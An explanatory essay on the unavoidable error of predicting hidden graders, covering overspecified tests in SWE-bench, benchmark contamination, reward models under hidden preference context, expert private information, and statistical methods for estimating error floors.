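| 1 | The behaviour in the description, almost word for word | Yes |
| 2 | Also details that a careful reader would infer, such as a standard error type | Yes |
| 3 | One valid choice among several, such as an exact error message | No |
| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix, such as a private function or an arbitrary placeholder value | No |

A single requirement that rejects a reasonable fix is enough for a score of 3 or 4, even if the judge expects most developers to make the choice the test accepts.

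The judges were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each read the description and the test code, but not the repository or the official fix. A task's final score is the lower of the two judges' scores, so Aggarwal and Hu flag a task as overspecified only when both judges give it at least a 3.

In the Django date-widget task, such a test rejects ordinary repairs. Thirteen of the fifteen systems that Gerek and colleagues studied extended the widget's existing handler for impossible dates to catch the new error. Given a year one larger than Python's usual maximum, their patches return "9223372036854775808-12-1" instead of the required "0-0-0", so all thirteen fail.

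Gerek and colleagues' checklist gave nine of the thirteen patches a perfect 1.0. It gave the official fix 0.773 because it required the widget's existing behaviour. An imitator that reasoned the same way would be wrong about all thirteen patches for the same reason. Many patches for one task therefore provide much less evidence about how predictable hidden tests are than the same number of patches for different tasks.

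### Checking the judges

Aggarwal and Hu tested the judges on tasks that earlier human reviews had sorted into good and bad. The known bad tasks were SWE-bench tasks that all three annotators had marked as likely to reject valid solutions, and SWE-bench Pro tasks that other researchers later repaired because their tests were too narrow. For the known good tasks, all three annotators had approved the tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 public submissions had solved the task with patches that differed from one another.

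The prompt was developed on 138 tasks, then run once on another 206. The judges flagged 89% of the bad tasks and 4% of the good ones. They caught 97% of the bad tasks from the original SWE-bench but only 78% from SWE-bench Pro. Pro's descriptions are longer and list more names and messages, so the judges treated more of what the tests check as already stated.

These error rates apply to clear cases, and the study didn't measure accuracy on borderline ones. There were only four false alarms, and in each the judges had found a real choice that the description left open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message. Nearly all the top submissions passed these tasks anyway, so the agents usually made the choice that the test required.

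### How common the problem is

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). The Verified figure is surprisingly high, because OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a human-validated subset. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, partly to remove tests that reject correct fixes.

OpenAI later found that many had survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

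- 35.5% had tests that enforce a particular implementation;
- 18.8% had tests for functionality that the description leaves out;
- 5.1% had other problems.

In one task of the second kind, the original code change fixed three problems in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed the tests for the other two.

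*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The first two categories contain about 75 tasks, so at least about 15% of Verified has these flaws, even if every task outside the audit is sound. Aggarwal and Hu's 23% is compatible with that minimum.

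OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1%). Excluding tasks whose main problem was that the tests were too weak leaves about 23% to 25% of the benchmark, less than the 35% that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged. One likely reason is that OpenAI's agents could search the repository, where existing code sometimes settles a detail that the description leaves open. An imitator with access to the repository could do the same.

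Tasks written from scratch can still be ambiguous. DeepSWE consists of 113 original tasks with hand-written tests that should accept any correct implementation. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classed 29 of the DeepSWE prompts (26%) as underspecified. In these tasks, the official solution includes some behaviour that the prompt at most implies and that most models leave out. No official test checks this behaviour, so it doesn't affect the official verdicts, and the 26% is not the share of tasks with overspecified tests.

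For example, one task concerns a monitoring tool that declares a website recovered after a set number of successful checks. The prompt doesn't specify whether the success count should then return to zero. The official solution resets it, but with the threshold set at two, all seven attempts that passed the official tests reported a count of 2. Two careful developers could write tests that disagree on whether the count should reset.

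Hidden tests can also be too lenient, in which case an imitator that notices a violated requirement and predicts a fail will be wrong. Yao and colleagues generated new tests for 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests in five benchmarks, and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. The rate was 7.6% on Verified and 29.2% on Pro. Stricter tests can create the opposite problem. Wu and colleagues report that the makers of a strengthened version of Verified inspected their new tests, found some tied to the official fix's particular behaviour in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them.

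### Relaxing the tests

On average, the top 30 submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Difficulty explains only part of this gap. The judges flagged 58% of the tasks that human annotators expected to take over an hour, compared with 13% of those expected to take under 15 minutes. But at every level of difficulty, the solve rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on flagged tasks.

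Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and reran the patches, because a low solve rate doesn't show that the failing patches were correct. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the description, the tests, the official fix and the judges' comments, and told it to relax only the requirements that the description leaves open. They counted a relaxed test as valid only if it still rejected the unrepaired code and accepted both the official fix and the patches that had already passed.

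They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the new behaviour without breaking anything else, and 1,331 of them (61%) now passed. Those 1,331 make up about 9% of all the verdicts on the 30 submissions. If they all counted as correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

One of the relaxed tests belongs to a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors. The issue is a request for Pylint to stop storing its data in a folder called `.pylint.d` and to follow a Linux convention that puts program data under `~/.local/share`. The hidden test requires the system's *cache* directory instead. None of the top 30 submissions passed it. The relaxed test accepts any absolute path that names Pylint, apart from the old folder and locations directly inside the home directory. All 30 submissions passed this version, including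 one that used the location named in the issue.

The same example shows how relaxing a test can go too far. The new version would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. To see how many patches pass only because a test is weaker, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. This let through 29% of the failed patches, mostly on five tasks. In four of those five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

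The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these patches that deserved to pass. When the model was free to leave tests alone and didn't see the judges' comments, it changed no tests in the 79 unflagged tasks, while 49% of the previously failing patches on flagged tasks still passed after its changes. This is better evidence that flagged and unflagged tasks differ, although the model that relaxed the tests was also one of the judges and may have repeated its earlier judgment.

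Benchmark makers can also add the missing requirement to the description, which moves it from the hidden information into the shared input. For *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) had AI agents examine attempted solutions, then revise the tests or add clarifications to the task. This took an average of 4.2 rounds per task, and they still discarded 35 of 237 tasks after a later audit.

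### What one fact about the tests is worth

The top 30 submissions to Verified solved about 75% of its tasks on average. An imitator that always predicted "pass" for them, without reading any task or patch, would be wrong about 25% of the time.

Now suppose somebody tells the imitator which tasks the judges flagged. It should predict "fail" on those tasks, where it will be wrong 31% of the time, and "pass" on the rest, where it will be wrong 12% of the time:

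0.234 × 0.31 + 0.766 × 0.12 ≈ 0.16

A single yes-or-no flag per task, computed from the description and the hidden tests, reduces the error from about 25% to about 16%. With the pass rates as forecasts, squared error falls from 0.19 to 0.13. Predicting "fail" only on tasks that annotators expected to take more than an hour to repair gives an error of about 24%, so the flag is not just a proxy for estimated repair time.

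The 25% and 16% figures are only upper limits on the error floor for these submissions, without and with the flag respectively. The first prediction ignores everything in the shared input. The second uses the flag, which the imitator wouldn't normally have, but also ignores the patches. An imitator that reads the patches can recognise many that are plainly broken, so the floor could be much lower in both cases.

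The drop of nine percentage points doesn't measure how much error hidden information causes either, because an imitator that reads the task may be able to guess the flag. For example, a bug report that describes a crash but not the correct behavior is an obvious candidate for a flag. The figures also apply only to these submissions, which date from May 2025 to February 2026.

### Guessing or remembering the requirement

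An overspecified test adds little irreducible error if most developers would make the choice it requires. Suppose a test requires one wording of an error message, and 95% of the tests written for such a task would require the same one. A patch that uses that wording has a pass probability of 0.95 and adds only 5% to the minimum rate of wrong verdicts on that item. The four false alarms on good tasks were probably of this kind.

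Existing code can also mislead an imitator, as it did for the date widget. Another Django issue is a request to restore the login form's limit on username length, using an attribute on the web page. Django's own text fields store such limits as the text "255". A patch that did the same produced the same page as the official fix, but failed because the test required the number 255. After Aggarwal and Hu changed the test to check the page itself, 22 of the 23 regraded patches passed. An imitator that relied on Django's usual practice would have expected them to pass the original test.

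A model may also have learned the unstated requirement in training. SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, so the original fix, its tests and the project's release notes can all end up in the training data. This is called *contamination*. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

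OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only its ID.

An imitator trained on the same public material may also have memorized some of the hidden tests. Its error on Verified could then be lower than the floor for new tasks, so a low error rate on an old public benchmark is weak evidence that hidden tests are predictable.

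It is hard to tell from a patch whether a system remembered the official fix or inferred it. Gerek and colleagues measured the share of the official fix's added lines that reappeared in each system's successful patches. It was 78% for a small model fine-tuned on similar tasks, 51% for a system built on Claude Opus 4.5, and 26% to 38% for the other thirteen. Memory could explain the high figures, but so could a similar coding style, and two correct fixes for a seven-line bug will often share lines anyway.

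Aggarwal and Hu propose a more direct test: ask models released at different times to supply the unstated details, first from the issue alone and then with access to the repository. If access helps, the model is probably inferring the details from existing code. If only models trained after the fix became public can supply them, those models have probably memorized them.

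## What if the grader is a person with private context?

Somebody could publish a hidden test file, but people rarely write down all their reasons for preferring one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns when such hidden context affects its training data.

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons usually assume that each response a has a score u(a) such that

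P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The model allows for people to choose inconsistently when two scores are close, but it assumes that everyone has the same scores.

### Ranking by average wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people differ, the fitted scores rank responses by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that people compare every pair equally often.

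The main step of the proof is to set the derivative with respect to u(a) to zero, which shows that at the best fit, the model's predicted win rates for a have the same total as the actual ones. A response with a higher score always has a higher total of predicted win rates, so it also has a higher total of actual win rates.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a software question in three ways. Specialists make up 60% of its users and beginners 40%, but the reward model's input doesn't show which group a user belongs to.

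| Answer | Value to specialists | Value to beginners | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical explanation | 10 | 0 | 6 | (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 |
| Plain explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 | (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 |
| Link to the manual | 2 | 2 | 2 | (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 |

The technical explanation has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. The reward model still ranks the plain explanation first because everybody prefers it to the link. If the developers dropped the link, which is nobody's favourite, the technical explanation would move to first place.

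The reward model also predicts the choices badly. Its fitted scores imply that 42% of users prefer the technical explanation to the plain one, but 60% do. Over the three kinds of comparison it gets 33% of choices wrong, while the best possible imitator gets 27% wrong. The extra error comes from the type of model, since no single set of scores can reproduce these win rates. A model that reads both answers together and can output any probability could reproduce them, which would remove a fifth of the error without learning anything about the users. *MiCRo* (2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model has "an irreducible error" when people fall into subgroups, but "irreducible" there means irreducible for that type of model.

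Borda count also rewards lying. If every specialist claimed to prefer the link to the plain explanation, the plain explanation's count would fall to 0.4, the link's would rise to 0.5, and the technical explanation would win with 0.6. Voting theorists have long known about this weakness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have it too.

### What comparisons leave out

A choice shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose the technical explanation actively misleads beginners, so that its value to them is −20 instead of 0. Every comparison comes out as before, but the explanation's average value drops from 6 to −2, making it the worst answer instead of the best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for choices of this kind, no method can always recover the ranking by average value, however many comparisons it has. Numerical ratings would help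 if people used the scale in the same way.

This loss can also be a protection. An average gives the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. Borda count uses only an answer's position in each person's ranking, so nobody gains influence by caring more. That is also why, in the college-admissions example, the low-income students who badly need to hear about the Pell Grant lose to a majority who mildly prefer other content.

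The fitted scores still rank responses by average value if the hidden context shifts each response's value by an independent random amount, drawn each time from the same well-behaved distribution. Passing whims might roughly fit this description, but income does not, because it changes the value of some answers far more than others.

### Predicting a spread of scores

*Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a partial remedy, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version the model predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for each response, and the chance that people prefer a to b is

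Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. More data doesn't shrink the variance to zero, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of examples.

One test used a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and for the other half the more harmless one. The model wasn't told which instruction applied. It attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the responses themselves, compared with 89% and 77% for models trained on only the helpful or only the harmless half. A second version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, gave 41%, compared with 63% and 53%. The percentages differ so much between the two versions that only the drop from separate to combined training seems informative.

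The spread can be used to score responses more cautiously. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and many work because the harmful answer is also the helpful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of such prompts. The second distributional version did so on 32.1% when responses were compared by their average scores, but on only 13.4% when they were compared by a score near the bottom of each response's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

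Such a model can detect that people disagree about a response, but it can't tell who likes it and who doesn't. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, show why this matters when a system takes several actions in a row. Suppose actions A and B please only the first group, and action C pleases only the second. All three have the same spread of scores, so the model can't distinguish doing A and B, which gives the second group nothing, from doing B and C, which gives each group something.

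### Keeping a policy for each group

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues keep a population of either policies (rules for how the system behaves) or reward functions. To select a member, their method shuffles the recorded preferences and goes through them in order, discarding every candidate that violates the current one. It skips any preference that all the remaining candidates violate. Each new shuffle puts a different group's preferences near the front, so different candidates survive. The method then makes small random changes to the survivors and repeats.

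This produces a set of policies that should contain a good one for each group, along with some compromises, rather than one policy that every group accepts. The supporting theorem is that, without noise, each group's best policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning roughly that no other policy satisfies all the same preferences and more. A policy that satisfies half of one group's preferences and half of another's can also be Pareto-optimal, so not every Pareto-optimal policy is some group's best.

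In a simulated grid where some people wanted the agent to use the top door and others the bottom one, the method found a policy for each group without knowing who belonged to which. A simpler method of training many policies served only one group. On the jailbreak test, averaging the scores of a population of reward functions reduced the rate to 17.6%, and using the low end of their scores reduced it to 15.0%.

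Someone still has to pick the right policy for a new user, which requires information about that user. In one experiment, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues picked the policy using a sample of one group's choices that was 2% of the size of the training set.

### Inferring what kind of person is choosing

*Variational preference learning* uses a person's earlier choices directly. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to convert a few comparisons by the same person into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that represent that person's tastes. The reward model then scores each new response using a sample from that distribution. The training data only has to show which comparisons came from the same person.

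With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the accuracy on new comparisons was:

| Simulated users | Ordinary model | Distributional model | Variational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with different favourite pets, disputed pairs only | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Two, valuing either helpfulness or honesty | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Four, each valuing a different quality | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The gains are large partly because Poddar and colleagues removed from the test any comparisons on which all the simulated users agreed. When two equally common users always disagree, the pass probability is 0.5 for every item, so an imitator that doesn't know which user is choosing can't exceed 50% accuracy. Real people agree about many answers, so knowing who is choosing would improve accuracy less.

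Developers now commonly put a person's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt and expect it to infer the person's preferences from them, according to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026). The paper argues that models don't do this well enough, and proposes also training the model on those comparisons at the time of use. This kind of error is reducible because the information is already in the prompt.

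### Only lasting context leaves a trace

A person's past choices help predict the next one only if the same hidden context affected both, as happens when that context persists. Poddar and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the answers that their model used to identify the user. With a quarter of the answers reversed, their model still beat the ordinary model, and longer histories helped. With half reversed, it did no better, because the answers carried no information about the user.

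Most people probably have both lasting tastes and passing moods. Suppose half of all users choose the more detailed answer 80% of the time, the other half choose it 20% of the time, and mood decides each case. An imitator with no information about the user's type is wrong half the time. A long history of the user's choices reveals the type and lowers the error to 20%, but more history can't lower it further, because the next mood hasn't happened yet.

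Asking the same person twice separates the error due to lasting taste from the error due to mood. In this example, one person gives different answers on two occasions with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, while two strangers differ 50% of the time. Half of each figure is the lowest expected squared error an imitator can reach, which is 0.16 with complete information about the person's lasting taste and 0.25 with no information about the person. The difference of 0.09 comes from lasting taste. The method assumes that the person has forgotten the first answer and that the two moods are independent, so asking again immediately would make people look more consistent than they are.

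We can't answer this question by measuring disagreement between different people. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% were near ties, with each model winning between 40% and 60% of the votes. The share was 41% on a platform for comparing code, even though voters there could see the code run.

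A 50% win rate could mean that each model clearly wins on half of the prompts, in which case an imitator that reads the answers could predict every vote. It could also mean that half of the visitors always favour one model's style, in which case a visitor's history would be enough to predict their votes. Or every vote could be a whim, which no extra information would help predict. Lee's margins are averages over many prompts and voters, so they are compatible with all three explanations.

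Professional judgement also varies from day to day. In a paper on criminal justice, the economist Mullainathan describes research showing that the same judge treats cases differently on different days, which behavioural scientists call noise. Eren and Mocan identified one cause in 2018 when they found that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. An imitator could look up the football results, so part of this noise is hidden information that nobody included in the case records.

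### Judges who see more than the file

An expert may know things that never reach the written record, which makes it hard to compare the expert with an algorithm. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions of what defendants would do if released. Although the algorithm does not predict the judge's decision, the judge's private information still complicates the comparison, because nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done.

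Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Half have a relative in court who promises to supervise them, and 10% of this half would commit a crime if released, compared with 40% of the other half. A judge who notices the relatives releases the first 50 defendants and jails the rest. An algorithm trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for everyone with this file and recommends releasing all 100, though the true risk for the whole group is 25%. The algorithm would appear to jail far fewer people without raising the crime rate among those released, but only because the judge used private information to choose the defendants it was trained on.

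If the judge had instead reacted to something irrelevant, such as a defendant's haircut, the released and jailed groups would both have a 25% risk and the algorithm's estimate would be correct. The records of released defendants can't show whether the judge reacted to something relevant. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would jail, which shows how such people behave.

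"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that following an algorithm's predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Mullainathan, a co-author, says judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. Whatever the judges learned in court did not make up for their mistakes. This doesn't imply that an algorithm would predict the judges well, because an imitator would have to reproduce those mistakes too.

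### Testing whether experts know something extra

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that distinguishes private information from inconsistency without asking anyone to judge the same case twice. It needs the recorded features of each case, the expert's prediction and the eventual outcome. Its starting assumption is that the expert has no useful information beyond the recorded features. In that case, once we know the features, the expert's prediction tells us nothing more about the outcome. The test works as follows:

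1. Pair up cases with the same recorded features, or very similar ones.
2. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Count the errors in the resulting dataset, and repeat the random swaps many times.
4. If the original predictions have fewer errors than nearly all the swapped versions, reject the starting assumption.

They applied it to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract who arrived at the emergency departments of three hospitals. The features, which included blood pressure and haemoglobin, were the nine used by the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. A decision to admit a patient counted as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days after an initial discharge.

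The doctors did poorly on simple accuracy. They admitted 86% of patients although only about 42% had a bad outcome, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with scores above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have missed 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, while the doctors missed about 1%.

In the test, swapping the decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have the bad outcome and discharged the one who didn't. If they had been guessing, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 18 billion tries. The doctors clearly knew something that the nine features left out. It may have been whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score ignores and the patient's electronic record may not show.

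An imitator that reads only those nine features can't reproduce the doctors' decisions perfectly, because the doctors sometimes treated identical-looking patients differently. The test also shows that some of this variation was informed, since mere inconsistency wouldn't be related to the outcomes. It can't detect private context unrelated to the outcome. If one doctor is more reluctant to admit people, the test treats that as noise, even though an imitator that knew which doctor was on duty could predict it.

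The result also depends on the decisions not affecting the outcomes, which is doubtful in a hospital. Admission makes it possible for a patient to have an urgent procedure, which then counts as a bad outcome. Alur and colleagues note that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether to do a procedure, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Writing the private judgement down

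Experts can also put their private judgement into words before grading starts. OpenAI's HealthBench does this for medical advice. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, such as which facts a response must include, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each criterion carries positive or negative points, so the rubric also records how strongly the physician cares about each part of a response, which a simple comparison leaves out.

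GPT-4.1 then checks which criteria a response meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For example, a physician might give 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking when the symptoms began and 5 for avoiding jargon. A response that does everything except ask about the symptoms earns 15 of the 20 points, or 75%. Another physician might give 10 points for asking about the symptoms and 5 for each of the other two criteria, and the same response would earn 50%.

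An imitator that sees the rubric only has to check whether the response meets each criterion, while one that doesn't has to guess what this physician wanted for this conversation. Many of the criteria are probably easy to predict because physicians share much of their training. Most would want a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, for example. The point values and optional criteria are likely to be harder to predict. Each conversation has its own rubric, so an imitator can learn physicians' general habits from past rubrics, but not the specific criteria in the next one.

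The criteria don't capture everything, because somebody still has to decide whether a response meets them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's assessments matched those of doctors about as well as doctors' assessments matched each other. That comparison is about applying the criteria, but two physicians might also have written different criteria. Asking several physicians to independently write rubrics for the same conversation would show how much a response's score depends on who wrote the rubric.

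## How can the unavoidable error be measured?

The most direct way to measure the error floor is to grade the same items twice, with new hidden information each time, and count how often the verdicts differ. This doesn't require an imitator. For code, two people would separately write hidden tests for each task, and both sets would run on every patch.

### Grading the same items twice

Take an item with pass probability η. If the two draws of hidden information are independent, the chance of one pass and one fail is 2η(1 − η). Over the whole stream, the disagreement rate is

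D = E[ 2η(X)(1 − η(X)) ]

Half of D is exactly the squared-error floor. The floor for wrong verdicts, R\*, is harder to get, because it also depends on how the uncertainty is spread across items. Write e for min(η, 1 − η), the lowest possible error on one item. The chance of disagreement on that item is then 2e(1 − e). Since e is at most one half, 2(1 − e) is at least 1, so the chance of disagreement is at least e. Averaging over items gives R\* ≤ D. For the other direction, 2e(1 − e) is a concave function of e, so Jensen's inequality gives D ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*). Solving for R\* gives

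(1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2 ≤ R\* ≤ D

In the coding stream, D is 14.4%, so the floor must lie between 7.8% and 14.4%. It would be 7.8% if every item were equally uncertain, and 14.4% if every uncertain item were a coin flip. The true value is 12%.

Four independent verdicts per item narrow the possible range for the error floor, because they show how concentrated the uncertainty is. In the coding stream, 10.4% of items would get two passes and two fails. If the same disagreement were spread evenly over all items, only 3.1% would split this way. Combining the two rates puts the floor between 12.0% and 14.1%.

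These figures assume unlimited items. With 1,000 items, chance alone moves a 14.4% disagreement rate by up to about two percentage points either way.

The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran this experiment on their own reviewers by sending a random 10% of the 2021 submissions to two separate committees without telling the committees (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 (23.0%) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. The lowest possible error rate for an imitator that reads only the paper is therefore between 13.3% and 23.0%.

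An imitator that rejects every paper would be wrong about 22.7% of the time, so judged by accuracy alone, reading the papers might not help at all. Squared error shows that it does help. Committees that accepted papers at random at that 22.7% rate would disagree on 35.1% of them. The actual disagreement rate is about a third lower, so the best forecast based on the paper has about a third less squared error than a forecast that gives every paper the same chance of acceptance.

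The 23.0% is probably too low because it treats the committees as agreeing on 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, it rises to 26.6%. In a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

The two draws have to vary in the same way as the real grader's hidden information. If one developer, or two copies of one language model, write both sets of tests, the two sets will tend to share the same arbitrary choices, and the disagreement rate will be too low. If the new authors know less about the project than the people who normally write its tests, the rate may be too high. When the real grader uses one fixed rubric, drawing a new rubric for every item also gives the wrong answer, because it measures the error of an imitator that has seen no verdicts. An imitator with enough past verdicts could learn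 the rubric.

### Separating noise from hidden information

Running the *same* tests twice on a patch measures only noise, because both runs share the hidden information. The tests in the basic coding stream are deterministic, so repeated runs would always agree. This agreement would not mean that an imitator could predict the verdicts perfectly, because its error floor would still be 12%.

The two experiments are most useful together. Let D_same be the disagreement rate when the hidden information stays fixed and D_new the rate when it is drawn afresh. Half of D_same is the squared error due to noise, and half of D_new is the total floor, so

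squared error due to hidden information = (D_new − D_same) / 2

In the flaky version of the stream, D_same is 9.5% and D_new is 21.2%, which again splits the error into 0.048 from noise and 0.058 from hidden information. Comparing one person's repeated choices with strangers' choices uses the same subtraction.

Three runs per patch are enough for this, two with one set of tests and one with the other. The NeurIPS experiment compared only the decisions of different committees, so it couldn't measure how often a committee would have reversed its own decision if it had met again with no memory of the paper.

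### Estimating the floor from soft labels

A *soft label* is a probability attached to an item, such as "70% likely to pass", in place of a single verdict. Ishida and colleagues point out that if soft labels equal η exactly, averaging min(η, 1 − η) over the items gives an estimate of the floor. This requires neither a trained model nor the items themselves, which helps when the items are private medical records. With 1,000 items, the estimate is within about 2.1 percentage points of the true floor with 95% confidence.

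Nobody observes η, so researchers usually substitute the share of passes among a few verdicts. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends collecting repeated labels for this purpose. But with few verdicts, the estimated error is too low on average. Suppose η = 0.6 and each item gets three verdicts. They are unanimous 28% of the time, giving an estimated error of zero, and split two to one the other 72%, giving an estimate of one third. The average estimate is 0.24, but the true value is 0.40. For the whole coding stream, the estimate would be 7.2% instead of 12%.

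With one verdict per item, the estimate is always zero. With two or three, the average is η(1 − η), so the method in fact returns the squared-error floor. More verdicts bring the average closer to the right answer. At η = 0.6, it is 0.30 with five verdicts, 0.35 with ten and just under 0.40 with fifty.

Ishida and colleagues show that knowing which verdict is likelier for each item removes the bias. If a pass is likelier, we can average the share of fails, which is 0.4 for these items however few verdicts each one has. In practice, we rarely know this. We can guess the likelier verdict from some of an item's verdicts and count errors in predicting another, but the guess is sometimes wrong, which makes the estimate too high. With η = 0.6, using the majority of three verdicts to predict a fourth gives an error of 0.47. Four verdicts per item therefore give one estimate that is too low on average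 and another that is too high.

In their 2025 paper, Ushio and colleagues worked out how quickly the bias shrinks as the number of verdicts per item, m, grows. On an item with pass probability η, the estimate is never too high on average, and it is too low by at most the smaller of

η(1 − η) / (m·|2η − 1|)  and  √(π / 2m)

When an item's verdict is fairly predictable, the first limit applies and the bias falls like 1/m, but it may fall only like 1/√m when the verdict is close to a coin flip. This is a problem for hidden tests that settle open choices, because their verdicts are close to coin flips.

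The main example is a two-class version of CIFAR-10H, whose 10,000 shrunken photographs each have about 50 human labels. The earlier guarantee allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is useless because the floor can't exceed 0.5. The new one allows up to 0.00276, but that calculation assumes the floor is at most 0.05%, an image model's error on the original CIFAR-10 labels. People disagreed more about the shrunken pictures, so the real guarantee for CIFAR-10H must be weaker.

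### Correcting distorted probabilities

Soft labels can also come from asking a person or a model how confident they are, but these probabilities may be systematically distorted. If someone says "70%" about items that pass 95% of the time, the unavoidable error will look much higher than it is.

Calibrating the probabilities against real verdicts is not enough to make the estimated floor accurate. If half of the items pass, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated but gives an estimated floor of 50%, even when x determines every verdict and the true floor is zero.

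Ushio and colleagues therefore use *isotonic calibration*, which keeps the items in order of their reported probabilities. It needs one real verdict per item and works as follows:

1. Sort the items from the lowest reported probability to the highest.
2. Find the sequence of probabilities that never decreases and has the smallest squared error against the verdicts.
3. Average min(p, 1 − p) over that sequence.

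For example, suppose six sorted items have the verdicts fail, fail, pass, fail, pass, pass. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method gives both a probability of one half. The fitted sequence is 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, and the estimated floor is one sixth. Six items are far too few in practice. Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true floor as the number of items, n, grows, if the reported probabilities rank the items correctly. However, its error may shrink only like the cube root of 1/n.

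They tested this on 10,000 simulated points whose true probabilities they knew and had deliberately distorted. The distorted probabilities gave a floor that was much too high, and calibration brought it close to the correct value. Calibration still worked well in simulations where up to about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order, as long as the labels had no other noise.

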